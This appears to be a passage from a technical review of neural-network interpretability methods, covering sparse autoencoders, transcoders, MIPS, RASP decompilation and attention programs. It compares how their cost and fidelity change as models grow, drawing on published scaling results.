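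As with feature absorption, someone who labelled this latent from the examples that activate it most would miss the exception, but here the weights show what causes it. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect by adding one to four copies of a first-layer latent's distracting word to the start of a text. The latent's average value fell as the number of copies rose. It is unclear how many latents have a distractor, because they give the share as over a quarter, over a third and a majority in different places. In ordinary text, between 5 and 25 percent of the passages that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor.

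They also found a few latents that depend on counts, such as one whose value tends to be higher when "games" occurs several times. No single pair of latents can express this, because the head spreads its attention over many tokens and adds up the results. The rules also simplify the attention score, which actually sums the contributions of all the latents at both positions, including those for position, so "if" might attract attention from a nearby "then" but not from a distant one.

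The rules also depend on the dictionary. A second training run gives partly different latents, so it would probably give partly different rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest training the SAEs so that short rules can describe how their latents interact. This could make the descriptions much easier to read, but it would also make it harder to tell whether the rules are short because the network is simple or because the training favoured latents that make it look simple.

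## How do cost and fidelity change as networks grow?

Published explanations of neural networks range from three lines of code for a small transformer to dictionaries with tens of millions of latents for a commercial language model. The short programs match their networks on most inputs, while the large dictionaries leave much of the model unexplained. Because these explanations also differ in what they describe and how researchers tested them, this gap is not enough to conclude that accuracy has to fall as networks grow.

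### The largest sparse autoencoders

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. They report latents that responded to the same concept in different languages and in images. A month later, Gao and colleagues described an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from GPT-4.

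The smaller of these dictionaries probably had more latents that ever activated. According to Gao and colleagues, about 15 million of their latents activated, compared with only 12 million of the 34 million for Claude.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2 percent on the usual loss-recovered measure, whose baseline sets the activations to zero. The two figures are compatible because language models improve slowly with extra compute. If the loss were 2.0 in the original model and 10.0 with the activations at zero, a score of 98.2 percent would mean a loss of 2.14 with the reconstruction, and that increase of 0.14 could correspond to a tenfold difference in training compute.

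The estimate also covers only one point in the network, five sixths of the way through. All the layers before and after it ran as usual. The researchers used passages of 64 tokens, which they admit may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also found that many latents, especially in GPT-4, still had no single clear meaning.

More recent work has covered more layers instead of making one dictionary larger. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the collection in December. Most of the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. The largest, at four layers of each model, have about 1 million.

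Covering every layer with SAEs takes many weights. An SAE needs one encoder weight and one decoder weight for each pairing of a latent with an activation entry. With 256,000 latents and 5,000 entries, that makes about 2.6 billion weights. One SAE per layer for a model with 60 such layers, roughly the shape of the largest Gemma 3 model, would need over 150 billion weights, more than five times as many as the model itself has.

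Cross-layer transcoders grow faster still, because each latent has a separate decoder direction for its own layer and every later one. With L layers, there are L(L + 1)/2 tables of decoder weights, which means 171 tables for 18 layers and 1,830 for 60. McDougall and colleagues skipped inactive latents, which reduced the computation so that it grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They still had to store every weight, so they had to spread the decoder over many processors. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

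### How fast does the error fall?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a result changes with size. Gao and colleagues fitted one to their GPT-4 autoencoders. If n is the total number of latents and k the number active at a time, their formula amounts to

error = 0.61 × k^0.26 × n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 × k^−0.085

An error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activation. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second term doesn't contain n, so adding latents can't reduce it. Working out the formula for a few sizes gives these errors:

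| Total latents | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 256 million | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 16 million latents and 32 active, about two thirds of the remaining error comes from the second term. Allowing more active latents lowers that term slightly, but people then have more latents to read for every token.

The last two rows go beyond anything the researchers trained, and a curve with no floor might fit the same experiments. Gao and colleagues were surprised by how much adding a constant improved the fit. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary of directions can hardly compress.

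Reducing the first term also takes a lot of compute. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder with n latents grew roughly as n^0.65, so ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. If each token also takes ten times as much compute, the total compute is about 45 times higher. The trend can't continue forever, because the number of training tokens per latent keeps shrinking.

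### The error that more latents do not remove

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) divides the error in an SAE's reconstruction into a part that a linear formula can predict from the original activation and a part that it can't.

A missing latent causes the first kind of error. If an SAE has no latent for the direction (0, 1), it reconstructs both (3, 1) and (3, 2) as (3, 0), so its error is always the second coordinate of the activation. A latent that switches on only above a threshold can cause the second kind. Suppose the latent for (1, 0) switches on only when the first coordinate exceeds 1, and then reconstructs that coordinate exactly. The activations (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (3, 0) then have errors of 0, 0.5 and 0 in the first coordinate, and no linear function of the activation gives all three errors.

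The researchers used existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted the formula on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, it predicted 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, and 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's size. Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, wider SAEs had less linear error, but about the same nonlinear error when the number of active latents stayed fixed. Engels and colleagues infer that new latents mostly capture features from the linear part. If both trends continue, even an enormous SAE would still have all of the nonlinear error and some of the linear error. That extrapolation is very uncertain, although the pattern held over several orders of magnitude in SAE size.

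The model seems to depend on at least some of the nonlinear error, so the error is unlikely to be harmless noise. Leaving it out raised the model's loss about as much, for its size, as leaving out the linear error did. However, SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it poorly and produced latents that were harder to interpret, which is consistent with noise.

The weak encoder explains only a little of the problem. When Engels and colleagues chose latent values with a slower method that works on each activation separately, the nonlinear error fell very slightly. Predicting part of the activation from the SAE outputs of earlier layers reduced the error more. Some of the error may also arise because some features are not single directions, since language models arrange some information in circles. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer designs that use planes or curved surfaces as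 their units. It is unclear how much of the error these designs will remove, and McDougall and colleagues still listed the search for truly nonlinear features as an open problem in 2025.

### Why MIPS runs out of time

The cost of an SAE grows quickly, but that of some steps in MIPS explodes. When the hidden states form 2ᵇ clusters, MIPS tries every way of labelling them with strings of b bits. It can give the first cluster any of the 2ᵇ strings, the second any of the 2ᵇ − 1 that are left, and so on, for a total of (2ᵇ)! assignments. For each one, it has to write out the resulting program and measure its length. At an assumed speed of 1,000 assignments per second, this would take:

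| Bits | Clusters | Assignments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 | Less than a second |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 40 seconds |
| 4 | 16 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 660 years |
| 5 | 32 | 2.6 × 10³⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ years |

Many of these assignments give nearly the same program, because reordering the bits or swapping 0 and 1 in any bit only changes the notation. For four bits, there are 4! × 2⁴ = 384 versions of each program. Trying only one version of each would cut the search to under two years, but searching with five bits would still take far too long.

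The formula search grows more slowly. With three variables and constants to choose from, MIPS can build 140,997 formulas of up to six symbols. There are 1.3 million with seven symbols, 1.8 billion with ten and 227 billion with twelve, so each extra symbol multiplies the work by roughly eleven. With ten variables instead of three, there are 15 times as many six-symbol formulas. A larger hidden state has more variables and also needs a formula for each of them.

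A slightly longer search might nevertheless have found the seven-symbol formula for addition in base 3. If the search could choose from the carry, the two digits and the base, there would be only 2.6 million formulas of this length, which a computer can check quickly. The limit of six symbols seems to have been a practical choice here.

The work of finding a lattice can also grow combinatorially with the size of the hidden state. The general method in *Opening the AI Black Box* calculates the volume of every cell it can form from the available difference vectors, and each cell needs one vector per entry in the hidden state. Thirty vectors can form 435 cells in two dimensions but 30 million in ten. The shortcut for affine networks avoids this problem by reading the directions from the weights.

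### Which steps could be cheaper?

The algebra that simplifies the weights is much less of a problem, since the computation it needs grows roughly with the cube of the hidden state's size. According to the journal version, some large recurrent language models also update their state linearly and perform as well as transformers. The same algebra could apply to them, but nobody knows whether their states would form the few clusters or the lattice that the later steps require.

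MIPS already uses gradient training instead of searching through whole programs, and a faster method might similarly replace the search over labels. For example, one could start with any assignment of labels to the 16 clusters, try all 120 swaps of two labels, keep the best one and repeat. This would take minutes instead of centuries, but it might miss the shortest program.

A language model could generate candidate formulas. GPT-4 Turbo solved addition in base 6, which MIPS did not, and checking a formula against a table takes far less computation than finding one. But the check must use the network's own hidden states, because a language model that recognises the task will probably generate the textbook algorithm, which could give the right answers without describing what the network does.

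The other program methods have already made this kind of trade. Huang and colleagues train gates to find the important part of a D-RASP program. Without the gates, the method would be impossible for most language models, because each layer multiplies the number of variables by 2 × (heads + 1). GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each layer would multiply the variables by 26, and the last layer alone would need about 6 × 10³² `select` lines.

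Gates can't solve every problem that arises as networks grow. A matrix that compares pairs of tokens has 22,500 entries for a vocabulary of 150, but 2.5 billion for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. One program for copying lists used a variable with an entry for every possible sequence of three tokens. Layer normalization is another obstacle. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that further training can let a language model use a fixed scaling factor with little loss in performance, but the resulting program would describe the retrained model rather than the original.

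Attention programs are cheap because the number of functions grows only in proportion to the number of heads. Hayes and colleagues paid about 9 cents per head, so cost would hardly matter even for a much larger model. But the functions leave out most of what the model computes.

### The methods side by side

For each method, the table lists the largest network researchers have applied it to and the most informative test result, which sometimes comes from a different network.

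| Method | Largest network | What had to be trained | What it explains | Fidelity test and result | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | GPT-4 | 16 million latents | The state at one layer | Substitution gave the loss of a model with 10 percent of the training compute | The error, and how one layer leads to the next |
| Attribution graph | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A cross-layer transcoder with up to 30 million latents | One prompt at a time | With all MLP layers replaced, an 18-layer model kept its top next token on 50 percent of selected prompts | Error terms and, in the original version, why heads attend where they do |
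| MIPS | A recurrent network with 81 hidden numbers; 7 among the successes | The network itself | A whole algorithm | Programs gave perfect answers on 32 of 62 tasks | Whether the network uses the program's variables |
| RASP decompilation | A transformer with 4 layers of 4 heads | Gates, scaling factors and some small replacement functions | A whole network trained on one task | Programs matched at least 90 percent of inputs for 17 of 28 networks | Networks with no short program, or whose layer normalization can't be fixed |
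| Attention programs | Llama-3B | Nothing; a language model wrote the functions | Where heads attend | Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent | What heads move, and all MLP layers |

These results come from tests too different to rank. The 16 percent increase in perplexity is an increase in loss of about 0.15, which puts it on the same scale as the GPT-4 substitution result. But Hayes and colleagues left three quarters of the attention patterns and all of the MLP layers unchanged, and they tested the models on simple children's stories. In the GPT-4 test, the SAE had to carry everything that the earlier layers passed to the later ones, on far more varied text.

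The standards for success differ just as much. A MIPS program fails if it makes a single mistake, and every SAE and attribution graph in the table would fail by that standard. But researchers test SAEs and attribution graphs by replacing part of the network or changing its hidden states, and a MIPS program can pass without either test.

Even the tests for SAEs measure different things. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend reporting reconstruction, recovery of known features and preservation of behaviour separately, because an SAE can do well on one and badly on another. A fair comparison across methods would apply all of them to one network and test them with the same interventions, but none of the studies in the table did this. The small transformer that copies lists would be a good candidate, since its short program is already known.

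### Does fidelity have to fall?

The best evidence that larger networks are harder to explain comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared models of different sizes with the same design and training set-up. With 32 active latents, the autoencoders for larger models needed more latents in total to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew. For a fixed number of latents, fidelity was therefore lower for larger models.

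Fidelity doesn't have to fall as networks grow, however. A larger model may use more features at once, in which case 32 latents would be too few. Allowing more would reduce the error but make the explanation longer. Larger dictionaries can also make written explanations more accurate. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues replaced the latents' values with predictions from short text patterns, such as a particular word followed by any token and then a comma. The resulting model did better than one that predicts each token only from the token before it, which is a low bar for a language model, and it improved as the dictionary grew.

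A larger network doesn't always need a longer explanation. Huang and colleagues extracted the same three-line program from the small one-layer and four-layer transformers that find the most frequent character, because the task was the same. Networks of equal size can also differ completely, as the ten counting networks did.

The results for MIPS are mixed evidence about how well it scales. It failed on all of the largest networks it was tested on, but at least one of them was probably much larger than its task required.

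Attention programs seem to fit larger models better, but the scores Hayes and colleagues report are too inconsistent to be good evidence of this.

These cases suggest that the variety of what a network has learned matters more than its number of weights. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple program, because its training text is so varied, but that it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads in real language models are an encouraging example. Extracting such a program from a large model would still require knowing which inputs belong to the task and checking that the rest of the model doesn't change the answer on any of them.
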